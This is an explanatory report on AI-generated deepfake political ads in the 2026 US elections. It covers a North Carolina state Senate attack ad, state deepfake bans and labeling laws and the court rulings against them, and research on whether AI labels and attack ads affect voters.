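Much of the litigation stems from a parody campaign ad that the online satirist Christopher Kohls posted in July 2024, which used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her candidacy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that such a video should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws. AB 2839 restricted deceptive AI content about candidates near an election and required satirists to label theirs. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content when users reported it.

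Kohls sued in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and X, the Babylon Bee (a satire site) and the video platform Rumble also brought challenges. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839, comparing it to a hammer where the state needed a scalpel. In August 2025 he struck down both laws, AB 2655 because it conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025), and AB 2839 on First Amendment grounds. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Mendez as saying that the state can't "preemptively sterilize" political content. MultiState's maps still showed California's law as blocked in July 2026.

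Hawaii's law banned deceptive AI content about candidates during most of an election year unless it carried a label. The Babylon Bee challenged that law too, and a federal judge struck it down in January 2026. California's law did exempt satire that carried a label, so it is too simple to say, as Wiley Rein's alert does, that both laws fell because they failed to exempt satire.

The fakes in the Montana case were easier to believe. A political committee called Accountability in State Government sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to include details such as pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained that this broke the state's 2025 deepfake law, and the state's campaign regulator wrote to the committee that he was investigating. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the regulator later said he would dismiss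 the complaints, but the judge let the committee's lawsuit go ahead.

On September 16, 2026, the judge held that Montana had a compelling interest in protecting elections but that its law wasn't narrow enough to survive strict scrutiny. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reported that the state can't stop the committee or its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, from using AI-generated ads in this election. The order protects only them, so the law still applies to everyone else in Montana. The flyer, which put a pride flag on a real photograph, is less obviously fake than Lee's ad, which shows a leg wrapped around an arm. If the First Amendment protects the flyer, it almost certainly protects Lee's ad.

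Minnesota has done better in court, though no judge has yet ruled its ban constitutional. Kohls also sued there, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had shared his Harris video. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend the ban. The same day she threw out a statement by the state's expert on misinformation, Jeff Hancock of Stanford, because it cited academic articles that ChatGPT had made up.

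The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with Provinzino on February 9, 2026. It ruled that Franson had waited too long to ask for an injunction. She did so 16 months after the legislature passed the ban, a delay that suggested little urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court also ruled that Kohls lacked standing, meaning that the ban didn't threaten him enough to let him sue. The judges concluded that the ban didn't apply to his video because he had put the word "parody" in its title.

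The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents Kohls, asked the full court to reconsider. It argued that the ban depends only on how realistic a video is and has no exception for a title, which people may not see when someone shares the clip. Satirists could reasonably worry about this. WashU Law's *Political Media* also interprets the Minnesota ban as applying with or without disclosure. But if the panel was right that one word in a title is enough, Lee's ad would be even safer, because his label was in the video itself.

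X has had the same difficulty in its own lawsuit, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. In December 2025, Provinzino refused to rule for X early in the case. FindLaw explained that she saw no sign that the ban had injured the company or that X was likely to violate it. X rewrote its complaint, and in September 2026 Minnesota asked her to dismiss that version too, as Law360 reported in *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

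Hawaii and Montana allowed deepfakes that carried a label, and California's broader ban exempted labelled satire, but all three states lost in court. Minnesota's ban is still in force, even though its text makes no exception for labels. It has survived largely because it is hard to challenge, not because of its merits. A satirist whose joke is obvious can't challenge the ban because it doesn't apply to him, and a campaign that wanted to publish a convincing fake would more or less have to say so in court. After the first California ruling, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considered the Minnesota and Texas bans legally vulnerable, and the later rulings give no reason to think they have become safer. Nobody is known to have sued over Maryland's ban, which has a narrower definition than California's and had been in force for only five months by election day.

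### FIRE's objections and the problem of late fakes

John Coleman of FIRE told WHQR that many deepfake bills are too broad because they cover parody, memes and ordinary commentary, and apply to people who merely share a clip. As a result, he said, legislators are "going after you, me, and Grandma". His description fits House Bill 1161 but is less fair to House Bill 934 and the Maryland ban, which exempt satire and cover only what an ordinary person would believe.

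Exceptions don't fully solve the problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as satire. In an election year, a regulator sent the Montana committee letters with a deadline to respond to complaints that he later dropped. Someone with less money or no lawyer might have stopped. In Maryland, the possible five-year sentence makes a wrong guess even riskier. Reason Foundation's *Maryland’s proposed deepfake criminalization threatens the First Amendment* (2026) objected to the House version of that bill for attaching such a penalty to terms it considered subjective.

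Coleman also warned that if candidates can sue over deepfakes during a campaign, courts will take ads down or block them temporarily while lawyers argue and the election approaches. North Carolina's House Bill 375, *AI/Ban Deceptive Ads* (2025), shows how this could happen. Despite its title, it is mostly a labeling law. But it tells judges to give deepfake cases priority and, if an election is coming, to grant an order whenever the candidate is more likely than not to win the case and the order is practicable. In 2022, Judge Gorham refused Lee's request to take Marcia Morgan's ad off the air. Under a rule like the one in House Bill 375, a judge who thought the candidate had a 55% chance of winning the case would have to block the ad before deciding whether it was legal.

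FIRE's alternative is counter-speech, or answering bad speech with better speech. This worked reasonably well in Wilmington. Bichler had about ten weeks to respond and did so in several interviews, and WHQR rebutted the claim about her supporters in detail. The columnist ended up closer to FIRE's view on bans, but not on labels, which Coleman opposes as compelled speech.

Counter-speech takes time, however. Public Citizen's *Tracker* makes the best case for bans, which is that someone could release a deepfake days or hours before an election, leaving no time to debunk it. In a similar case, two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss buying votes. Slovak law imposed a campaign silence at the time, which made the recording even harder to answer. His party came second, but nobody has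 shown that the recording was the reason.

This argument also addresses Kennedy's reasoning in *Alvarez*. He relied on the public's ability to find out the truth, for example by checking a list of medal winners, but a voter who hears a fake recording on the way to the polls has nothing similar to check. However, the argument supports only a narrow ban, on fakes that people would believe and that appear too late to correct. It doesn't justify banning deepfakes in Maryland when no election is near, or banning Lee's ad.

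A Utah proposal is closer to what the argument supports. *Prohibiting AI Election Interference* (Balderree, 2026), a state senator's outline from August, would forbid political deepfakes for 45 days before a convention, primary or general election. The ban would cover only AI media "so realistic a reasonable person would believe it is real", and only if the person depicted hadn't consented and the media was meant to injure a candidate or influence the result. A court might still strike it down, since Montana's law failed even though it too applied only for a limited period. But it would have a better chance than a year-round ban or one that applies whether or not viewers are fooled.

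Even a well-drafted ban would do little about a deepfake that appears on the Sunday before an election. A judge is unlikely to hear the case before Tuesday, and a conviction the following year won't change the result. The ban would have to work by deterrence. That might work on a candidate who could lose the office for violating it, as in Minnesota, but probably not on someone posting anonymously from another country.

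Mail voting also makes it harder to say when it is too late to correct a deepfake before people vote. North Carolina starts mailing absentee ballots 60 days before a general election, which in 2026 was September 4, less than two weeks after Lee's ad began to circulate. A ban covering only the last 30 or 45 days before the election would not protect the state's earliest voters from a convincing fake released in late August.

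## Labels saying that AI was used

Disclosure laws leave deepfakes legal but require an AI label on them. Lee and Bichler both thought campaigns should provide one. In WHQR's *Slopping Towards Bethlehem*, Lee said he had added his label "because it's the right thing to do", and Bichler said that asking for honesty about how a campaign made its message "isn't a restriction on free speech". They still disagreed about the ad. Lee wrote that anyone who uses AI must use it honestly, and he thought he had done so. Bichler objected to the video itself, which would have stayed on the air even with a perfectly clear label.

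### What Lee's label tells viewers

Lee's label attributes the "silly video clips" to AI, and the word "generate" makes it fairly clear that the campaign didn't just retouch a recording. Some official labels are vaguer. According to WashU Law, California requires political committees to use the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", which could describe either an invented scene or a heavily edited photograph.

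But hardly anyone needed the label, which begins "You guessed it!", because most viewers had surely guessed already that the ad used AI. The label probably gave the campaign evidence that it was joking. The small print in *Hustler* and the word "parody" in the title of Christopher Kohls's video served the same purpose. Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the Texas House, was more direct than Lee. The Texas Tribune reported that she used deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping to mock her opponent's voting record, and that a narrator ends the ad by calling it "a parody using AI video tools".

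The label gives viewers no reason to doubt the narrator's claim about Bichler's supporters. Some viewers might trust the claim a little more because the campaign was open about using AI in the clips, though nobody has tested this.

Whether the label would satisfy a disclosure law depends mostly on whether the law prescribes exact words. California's does, so Lee's joking label would fail there at any size. Other states let campaigns choose the wording but regulate the label's size and how long it stays on screen.

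### Senate Bill 88

WHQR reported that three years earlier Lee had co-sponsored Senate Bill 88, which would have required a label on any campaign ad with AI-generated content. That report doesn't quite match the legislature's records.

When Lee became a sponsor, the bill had nothing to do with AI. Senators filed it on February 9, 2023, as the North Carolina General Assembly's *Election Day Integrity Act* (2023), mainly to require postal ballots to arrive by 7:30 p.m. on election day instead of up to three days later. Ballotpedia's *Election legislation roundup* (2023) listed Lee among its 20 sponsors that month, all Republicans. The bill then sat in committee for 16 months, while the legislature changed the postal deadline through a different law.

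On June 20, 2024, a Senate committee threw out the whole text and put in a new one, which UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 88 (2023-2024)* describes. Most of the new version was about challenging the ballots of dead voters and people serving felony sentences, checking signatures on absentee ballots, and limiting changes to local governing boards. One section dealt with AI. It required a label if a campaign made any part of an ad with generative AI and the AI content did at least one of the following:

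- appeared to show a real person doing something that never happened;
- was meant to injure a candidate or deceive people about a ballot issue;
- gave voters false or misleading information.

This is much narrower than "any" ad with AI content. A candidate could have used AI to draw a sunrise behind her name without labelling the ad. Staff at the North Carolina General Assembly summarised the section as covering "certain misleading uses" of generative AI in print, on radio and on television, so an ad that ran only online would not have needed a label.

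Lee voted for this version. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #612* (2024) records that the Senate approved it 26 to 18 on June 25, and its *Senate Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #620* (2024) records a vote of 28 to 19 the next day. Both votes split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against. The Democrats included DeAndrea Salvador, who had co-sponsored her own deepfake bill that spring, so she was presumably voting against other parts of the package. Lee may likewise have voted for the package because of its other parts, so his vote is only weak evidence of what he thought about labels.

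The House received the bill on June 26, gave it a first reading and sent it to the House Rules Committee. LegiScan's *NC S88* lists no action after that, and the bill died when the session ended.

The House had meanwhile passed a simpler bill. The North Carolina General Assembly's *H.B. 1072* (2024) would have required the sentence "This advertisement was created using artificial intelligence" on every political ad made even partly with AI, including emails, texts and automated calls. UNC School of Government's *Require Disclaimer/Use of AI in Political Ads* (2024) shows that the bill reached the Senate Rules Committee on June 27 and went no further. Republicans controlled both chambers, which had voted for labels within days of each other. Axios' *NC looks to regulate AI use in political ads* (2024) reported that the House bill had support from both parties, while the Senate had tied its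 version to controversial election changes as lawmakers were finishing most of the year's work.

If Senate Bill 88 had become law, Lee's ad would have broken it. The AI section was due to take effect on July 1, 2024. The ad shows a real person doing something that never happened, and the campaign made it to hurt a candidate. Either would have been enough to require a label stating that the sponsor had edited or created the content "in whole or in part with the use of generative AI". The campaign's joke doesn't use that wording, and the summary of the bill lists no exception for satire. Omitting the required wording would have been a Class 1 misdemeanour, even though Lee's own wording is arguably clearer.

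### How Michigan's laws work

Michigan has two laws on AI in political ads, both in force since February 13, 2024. One covers nearly all paid ads with AI content, and the other covers only deceptive fakes close to an election.

The first, a section of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Campaign Finance Act*, applies to any paid ad about a candidate, an election or a ballot question if AI wholly or substantially generated an image, a sound or a video in it. It applies whether or not the ad is misleading, so it covers flattering pictures too. The campaign must state that AI generated the ad "in whole or substantially", but can otherwise choose the wording.

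In a video with sound, the label must stay on screen for at least four seconds in letters at least as large as most of the other text. Someone must also read it aloud for at least three seconds at the beginning or end. In a printed ad, the label must match the size of most of the text.

The act exempts satire and parody, broadcasters that are paid to carry an ad, and publishers that have told advertisers about the rule. A first violation costs up to $250 and later ones up to $1,000 each. The act treats "each qualified political advertisement" distributed or aired as a separate violation. A hundred broadcasts of one unlabelled ad could cost up to $99,250 if officials counted every broadcast, but only up to $250 if they counted the ad once, which would do little to deter a campaign buying television time.

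The second law, a section of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law*, bans some deceptive AI media unless it carries a label. It covers media that shows someone saying or doing something they didn't, if a reasonable viewer would believe it. Distributing such media is a crime only within 90 days of an election. Prosecutors must show that the person knew it was false, that they meant both to harm a candidate and to change votes through deception, and that the harm and the deception were reasonably likely to happen. A first offence can bring 90 days in jail, and a second within five years is a felony.

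A campaign avoids all this if it discloses that someone manipulated the media by technical means and that the speech or conduct "did not occur". In a video, the notice must stay on screen throughout. If the campaign altered an existing photograph or recording, it must also cite the original. Candidates can ask a court for a permanent order against the ad, but not for a preliminary one. That rules out the hasty takedowns that John Coleman of FIRE worried about, but a candidate may have to wait until after the election for any order.

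Lee's ad wouldn't have needed a label under the second law, because no reasonable viewer would believe the contortion. The first law would have applied unless the ad counted as satire. If it did apply, the label's wording, "AI was definitely used to generate", would probably have been close enough to the required statement, though a strict official could object that it refers to the clips and not to the whole ad. The campaign would also have needed someone to read the label aloud.

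### Michigan's law and the ads of 2026

Campaigns in Michigan have made startling AI ads while complying with the state's labeling law. In June 2026 Aric Nesbitt, a Republican state senator then running for governor, released an AI video of himself driving a tractor towards the Democratic governor, Gretchen Whitmer, who had fallen to the ground. Bridge Michigan reported that an AI-generated Dana Nessel, the state's Democratic attorney general, delivers the legal notice at the end, saying that Michigan law "requires me to tell you" that AI made the whole video.

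Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democrat who helped write the law, told the outlet that the law's drafters "hadn't even considered" AI ads that might incite violence, and that she wanted to look at it again. A better label would not help prevent violence, because someone inclined to attack the governor presumably knows that the tractor isn't real.

Perry Johnson, another Republican candidate for governor, published a six-minute AI video in which he chases his rival John James and tackles him on a golf course. Johnson then pulls off James's mask to reveal Jocelyn Benson, the leading Democrat. Nobody would believe this video either, and it could well qualify as satire.

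State officials told Bridge Michigan that they had received only one campaign finance complaint over a missing AI label since the law took effect. Campaigns may have been following the rules, or few people may have bothered to report violations. The complaint concerned an ad from Michigan Values PAC against Bridget Brink, a Democrat running for Congress. The PAC denied using AI. The state also doesn't apply the label rule to federal candidates, because the act's definition of "candidate" excludes them, although legislators had meant to include them. Officials were still considering whether the rule might cover outside spending on federal races.

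Axios reported that Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, drew wide attention with an AI image that made him look more muscular. A candidate for governor would have to label such an image in a paid ad, but Rogers apparently wouldn't.

### Compliance in other states

Michigan's campaigns seem to have been unusually careful about labeling their use of AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no AI notice. Most of those campaigns didn't necessarily break a law. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blamed the missing notices on the patchwork of state rules. Exceptions for satire and federal candidates exempt more ads.

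Some campaigns omit the label where the law does require one. Democrats reported Bruce Blakeman, a candidate for governor of New York, to election officials for missing labels. His campaign put out a 43-second video in which AI-generated copies of Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani walk through a park and talk about themselves in unflattering terms. Goldin (2026) noted in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that small text naming Blakeman's campaign as the sponsor stays on screen throughout, but that AI is never mentioned.

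In Washington State, Republicans answered a complaint in October much as Lee had answered his critics. A Republican-backed committee had sent out a mailer showing Michael Shepard, a Democratic candidate for the state Senate, holding a lit match to someone's back pocket as money spilled out. Democrats alleged that the committee had used AI to put a real photograph of Shepard into the scene without disclosing it. State senator Chris Gildon replied that "no one on Earth believes" Shepard is setting people's trousers on fire (Santos, 2026, *Republican-backed PAC accused of violating Washington AI ad law*).

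This may be a good answer under Washington's law. A candidate who sues must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the media "realistically" showed something that didn't occur and gave a fundamentally different impression from the original. A clear label is a defence, so the committee could have avoided most of the argument by adding a one-line label.

These laws are also too new to have been enforced much. Oregon's label rule took effect before the 2024 election, but OPB (2026) reported that it was not tested until 2026.

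### Labels inside the file

A few states also require the label in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture or sound, such as the date of a photograph. WHQR names Colorado and Utah as the states with this rule, while *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* gives Colorado and Washington as examples. Both lists may be incomplete.

Metadata is mainly useful to platforms, journalists and investigators, because viewers don't see it unless they open the file with suitable software. Utah's 2024 law requires a record that reveals tampering and shows who created the media, who edited it and whether they used AI. Software can make tampering detectable by computing a short code from the file's contents and signing the code with a secret digital key. If anyone later changes the video, its contents no longer match the code, which shows that the record can't be trusted.

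The record is easy to remove entirely. Many platforms strip metadata when users upload a video, and a screen recording doesn't include the original's metadata. Television broadcasts and paper mailers don't carry metadata to the viewer.

A metadata rule would have been pointless for the yoga ad, since Lee admitted using AI. It would be much more useful in a dispute like the one over Brink, where the sponsor denied using AI. An intact record could have settled that dispute in minutes, though a sponsor who wanted to hide its use of AI would have a strong reason to delete the record.

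### The compelled-speech objection

Coleman told WHQR that FIRE opposes both bans and mandatory labels, because a required label is compelled speech. The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. One leading case is *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of the money they collected went to charity. The US Supreme Court struck down the rule, even though the information was true and donors would have wanted it. The Court noted that the state could publish the figures itself.

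The usual reply is that campaigns already have to say who paid for their ads, and courts have long accepted this. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which also freed companies to spend on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld a federal rule requiring sponsors to identify themselves in broadcast ads, including on screen for at least four seconds. They reasoned that such a notice helps voters judge what they hear and doesn't stop anyone from speaking. They applied the "exacting scrutiny" test, which requires a notice to be substantially related to an important government interest. This test is easier to pass than the strict scrutiny that courts apply to bans.

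An AI label looks like a small addition to the sponsor's name. But there are reasons why a judge might treat it differently:

1. The sponsor's name identifies who is speaking, and voters can use it to work out the speaker's motives. An AI label describes how someone made the pictures. No state makes campaigns disclose that they hired an actor or used ominous music, and a judge could ask why AI should be different.
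2. Few viewers think less of an ad because it names a sponsor. Many distrust AI, so the state would be making a speaker include something that weakens the message.
3. A label can spoil a joke. Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris depends partly on how long it takes the viewer to catch on.

The size of the label also matters. California's AB 2839 required the label on satire to be as large as the largest text in the video. Judge John Mendez found in 2024 that such a label would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video, leaving no room for the parody. Michigan's rule is milder and exempts satire.

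The first reason is weaker when a fake is convincing. If viewers think they are watching a real recording of a candidate, the fact that AI made it matters far more than who paid for it. Using an actor or music rarely misleads viewers in this way. A short, factual label on realistic fakes therefore has a decent chance of surviving in court, though Hawaii and Montana lost cases over laws that allowed deepfakes if they were labelled.

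The argument that labels correct a false impression hardly works for an ad like Lee's, which gives nobody one. A judge would probably see little purpose in requiring a label there. Lee's campaign lost nothing by adding a label, but it chose the wording and made it funny. Senate Bill 88 would have required an official sentence instead, under threat of prosecution, and FIRE's objection to that seems sound.

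### Experiments on labels

In two experiments with 7,579 Americans, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) tested labels on social media posts containing misleading AI-generated images. Some labels explained how the image was made, and others warned that it could mislead. Every label lowered belief in the post's claim, but labels that said only that AI was used did little to change whether people said they would like or share the post. A label on Lee's ad could do little to reduce false belief, because almost nobody believed that Bichler had wrapped her leg around her arm.

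A deepfake can influence people even when they know it is fake. In three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants, the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral failing. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. Most of them still relied on the confession when they answered questions about the person's guilt, including many who said they had believed the warning. The researchers acknowledge that the task may explain part of this, because people asked to judge someone's guilt may feel they should use whatever they have been shown.

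This is a serious problem for labels on believable fakes, such as the video of James Talarico admiring his old posts. The finding is harder to apply to the yoga ad, because a real confession is evidence of guilt but an impossible stretch wouldn't be evidence of anything. Clark and Lewandowsky didn't measure the vague bad feeling that a video like the yoga ad might leave.

Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) tested whether labeling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. They gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference. The messages were text only, but the result suggests that the words "AI was definitely used" would do little to weaken what Lee's narrator said about socialists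 and the police.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found a different effect with news headlines. Their 4,976 American and British participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by people. Labelling a headline false had about three times as large an effect. The two results are compatible because doubting a reported fact is different from rejecting an argument. If the headline result carries over to ads, Lee's label may have made some viewers more sceptical of the claim about Bichler's supporters. Their scepticism would have been warranted, but the label would have cast the same doubt on a true claim.

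Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University (2024) showed about 1,000 people ads for fictional candidates, some with the label wording that Michigan or Florida requires. Viewers thought less of a candidate whose ad had a label, and labels on attack ads hurt the attacker rather than the target. Label requirements therefore put campaigns that obey the law at a disadvantage to those that leave the label off.

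Lee voluntarily risked this penalty. His ad was so obviously artificial that viewers who dislike AI would probably have held its use against him even without a label. The label's joke, "You guessed it!", may have softened the effect. Brennen's team tested sober, official wording, so their results can't show whether a joke does better.

Labels can also affect how people see unlabeled material. In two experiments with more than 6,800 participants, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false headlines but not others. This made the false headlines without warnings slightly more believable, apparently because people assumed that someone had checked them. Ads may work the same way. A North Carolina voter used to labels on obvious fakes like Lee's might have been a little more likely to believe the unlabeled barn dance video of Jamie Ager.

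## Whether such ads change votes

WHQR's columnist reported that, according to experts, campaigns keep making attack ads because "they work". Lee's loss is very weak evidence about his ad's effect, because an ad can help a candidate who still loses, and voters in District 7 had plenty of other reasons to choose Bichler. Experiments provide better evidence, although hardly any have tested an ad like this one.

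### The result

Bichler beat Lee, the only other candidate, by 4,817 votes, 48,535 to 43,718, according to the official canvass of November 24 in the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *November 03, 2026 General Election Results by Contest* (2026). Her two-party share, meaning her share of the combined Democratic and Republican vote, was 52.6%.

Bichler discussed the ad with Smelser after her win, but neither candidate is in a good position to judge its effect on the vote. They know how many people voted for them but not why, and both have an interest in how the result is explained.

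Democrats also did very well almost everywhere in this election. Rowe (2026), in *What Senate races are left to be decided*, described sweeping victories that gave the party control of both houses of Congress. Schachtman (2026), in *Election 2026*, reported that Democrats swept the races for school board and county commissioner in New Hanover County. Lee's ad wasn't about any of those candidates. Schachtman's *Cape Fear region General Assembly candidates on election results* (2026) called the party's legislative success in the county surprising, so something local observers hadn't expected was influencing voters there. That could have been the ad in Bichler's race, but the ad can't explain the other results.

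### Comparing Bichler with other Democrats

Measuring the ad's effect would require knowing how Bichler would have done without it. The usual substitute is to compare her with other Democrats, but the result depends heavily on which ones.

Roy Cooper, the former governor, won 2,480,649 votes for the US Senate against 1,648,867 for the Republican Michael Whatley. His two-party share was 60.1%, 7.5 points above Bichler's. That gap doesn't measure the ad's effect, because her district may be more Republican than the state and Cooper was far better known than she was. The Democrats in the three races for the state Court of Appeals, whom few voters could have named, got about 57%, so perhaps 3 points of Cooper's share came from his own appeal or Whatley's lack of it.

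Comparing Bichler with Cooper inside District 7 would be fairer because it would remove the difference between the district and the state. The canvass doesn't divide his votes by state Senate district, so someone would have to add them up by precinct and estimate the split in any precinct that the boundary crosses. Even then, the comparison wouldn't separate the ad's effect from the effects of Cooper's popularity, Lee's advantages as an incumbent, the money both sides spent and the other ads in the race.

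Another approach is to look at change over time. David Hill took 43.74% of the vote against Lee in 2024, so Bichler did 8.9 points better than he had. But Democrats improved across the state, and there are several ways to measure by how much:

| Statewide comparison | Democrat's two-party share, 2024 | Democrat's two-party share, 2026 | Change | Bichler's change minus statewide change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
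| State Supreme Court (Riggs, then Earls) | 50.0% | 58.9% | +8.9 | 0.0 |
| President, then US Senate (Harris, then Cooper) | 48.4% | 60.1% | +11.7 | −2.8 |
| Governor, then US Senate (Stein, then Cooper) | 57.8% | 60.1% | +2.3 | +6.6 |

Going by the Supreme Court races, Bichler improved on Hill exactly as much as an average Democrat would have, which suggests the ad had no effect. If the baseline is Kamala Harris's result, Bichler fell almost 3 points short of expectations, and Lee's supporters could credit the ad. If it is Josh Stein's, she beat expectations by 6.6 points, and her supporters could say the ad backfired.

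The Stein comparison is the least fair of these, because his opponent in 2024 was Mark Robinson, whose campaign had collapsed in scandal. The Supreme Court comparison is probably the best, since both races were for the same kind of office and both Democrats were sitting justices. Hill's figure is a share of all votes, not a two-party share. If a third candidate took 3% in 2024, Bichler's improvement shrinks to about 7.5 points and every figure in the last column falls by 1.4 points, which is twice the effect researchers usually find for a political ad.

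The 2022 race doesn't help much as a comparison because the legislature redrew the state's Senate districts in 2023, so Marcia Morgan, the Democrat that year, and Bichler weren't running in quite the same district. WHQR's *Incumbent Republican Michael Lee wins tough race for State Senate District 7* (2022) gave a preliminary result of 51% for Lee and 48% for Morgan. That suggests a Democrat could have won the seat in an ordinary year, which fits Billman's description of a district the party keeps targeting.

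### Comparing District 7 with similar districts

The closest thing to a control group is District 42, in the Charlotte area, where the same two candidates ran in 2024 and 2026. Woodson Bradley, a Democrat, beat the Republican Stacie McGinn by about 200 votes in 2024. In 2026, Bradley won 58.9% of the two-party vote, a gain of 8.8 points, compared with 8.9 points in District 7.

This is only weak evidence that the yoga ad made no difference, because the two districts differed in other ways. Bradley had become the incumbent, which normally helps, while Lee was the incumbent both times. Lee also faced a different opponent the second time. Bichler may have been a better candidate than Hill, and a stronger campaign could have offset any harm from the ad. Charlotte and Wilmington also have different voters, who may have reacted differently to national politics.

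Other Republican senators also lost or nearly lost. Lisa Stone Barnes lost District 11 with 47.3% of the two-party vote, almost the same as Lee's 47.4%. Buck Newton lost District 4 with 48.8%, and Danny Britt kept District 24 by only 227 votes. Lee's defeat therefore doesn't need a special explanation. But the districts have different histories and mixes of voters, and their candidates ran their own ads, so the similar percentages may be a coincidence.

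The canvass also shows that Bichler, like Democrats across the state, did better in early voting than on election day. She won 56.3% of the two-party vote at early voting sites and 43.2% on election day. Cooper had a slightly bigger gap, with 64.7% of the early vote and 49.4% on election day. The pattern reflects when each party's supporters like to vote, rather than a reaction against the August ad that later faded.

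The ad would have needed an unusually large effect to decide the race. For Lee to win, 2,409 of Bichler's voters (2.6% of everyone who voted for either candidate) would have had to choose him instead. If Lee lost his seat because the ad disgusted people, at least that many must have switched from him to Bichler, or a larger number must have stayed at home. Most estimates of a single ad's effect are well below 2.6%.

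### Research on attack ads

*The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, a 2007 meta-analysis by the political scientists Richard Lau, Lee Sigelman and Ivy Brown Rovner, combined the results of 111 earlier studies to test whether attack ads work. People remembered negative campaigns somewhat better than positive ones, and they tended to like both the target and the attacker less. The researchers found no reliable evidence that going negative wins votes.

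This result counts against the view of the experts WHQR had in mind, but it doesn't show that every attack fails, since an average can include some ads that help and others that backfire. The studies also varied widely in quality, and in many of them people watched an ad for an invented candidate in a laboratory.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck avoided most of these problems in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020). During the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 experiments on a total of 34,000 people. Each week they randomly assigned people to watch either real ads from the campaign or a car insurance commercial, then asked everyone about the candidates. Because chance decided who saw what, any reliable difference between the groups had to come from the ads.

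The ads moved opinions of the candidate they were about by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved intended votes by about 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Attack ads were about as effective as positive ones, and the effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents. The similarity across these groups makes it less likely that the small average came from large opposing effects that cancelled out.

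An effect of 0.7 points in District 7 would mean about 650 people changing their vote, which would move the margin by about 1,300 votes. Bichler would have won comfortably whether the ad had helped Lee by that much or hurt him. A shift that small can't be seen in the table above, where reasonable comparisons differ by more than 9 points.

There are reasons to expect a larger effect in a state Senate race. Nearly everyone in 2016 already had a firm opinion of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, while many people in Wilmington probably first heard of Bichler during the campaign. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) found that television ads mattered much more in down-ballot races than in presidential ones between 2000 and 2018. The down-ballot races they studied were for offices such as state treasurer and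 attorney general. They didn't include state legislative races, but voters usually know even less about the candidates in those.

The effects of ads fade quickly. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let Alan Gerber and colleagues choose at random when about $2 million of television and radio advertising would start in different parts of the state. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reports that the television ads strongly affected whom people planned to vote for, but that most of the effect was gone within a week or two. An ad that people saw only in late August would have had little direct influence by November. It would have mattered more if the campaign kept airing it, or if news coverage kept reminding people of it.

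### Backlash against the sponsor

WHQR thought the ad would change few minds among committed Republicans or Democrats but could put off unaffiliated voters. The meta-analysis supports this concern about negative ads in general. Lee also gave up a common protection against backlash by releasing the ad through his own committee rather than an outside group.

Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky measured that protection in three experiments, reported in *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015). They showed people the same attack ad but varied who had paid for it. The ad hurt the candidate it was meant to help less when a party sponsored it, and especially when an outside group did, mostly because many voters didn't connect the candidate with the ad. Lee had that protection in 2016, when the state party paid for his attack ads.

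The subject of an attack seems to matter as well. Kim Fridkin and Patrick Kenney (2011) compared ads in US Senate races with voters' opinions of the candidates, and found that harsh attacks did the most damage when they concerned something relevant to the job. Support from people who want to defund the police is relevant, if it's true, but a leg wrapped around an arm isn't. The ad may therefore have put its most serious charge next to pictures that gave voters a reason to ignore that charge, though the pictures were also why people in Wilmington were talking about the ad at all.

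Bichler's answers to reporters probably added to any backlash, because people could have heard her description of Lee ("incredibly creepy") without seeing the ad. Ordinary experiments that show people an ad on a screen don't measure this effect. In a real campaign, the target replies, journalists check the claims, and the argument may reach more people than the ad did.

### Experiments on political deepfakes

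Most experiments on deepfakes have used convincing ones. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran two of the largest, with about 5,750 Americans, for *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025). They hired an impersonator to act out invented scandals involving Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, and used software to put Warren's face on the impersonator. In the first experiment, some people saw the deepfake, while others got the same scandal as audio or text.

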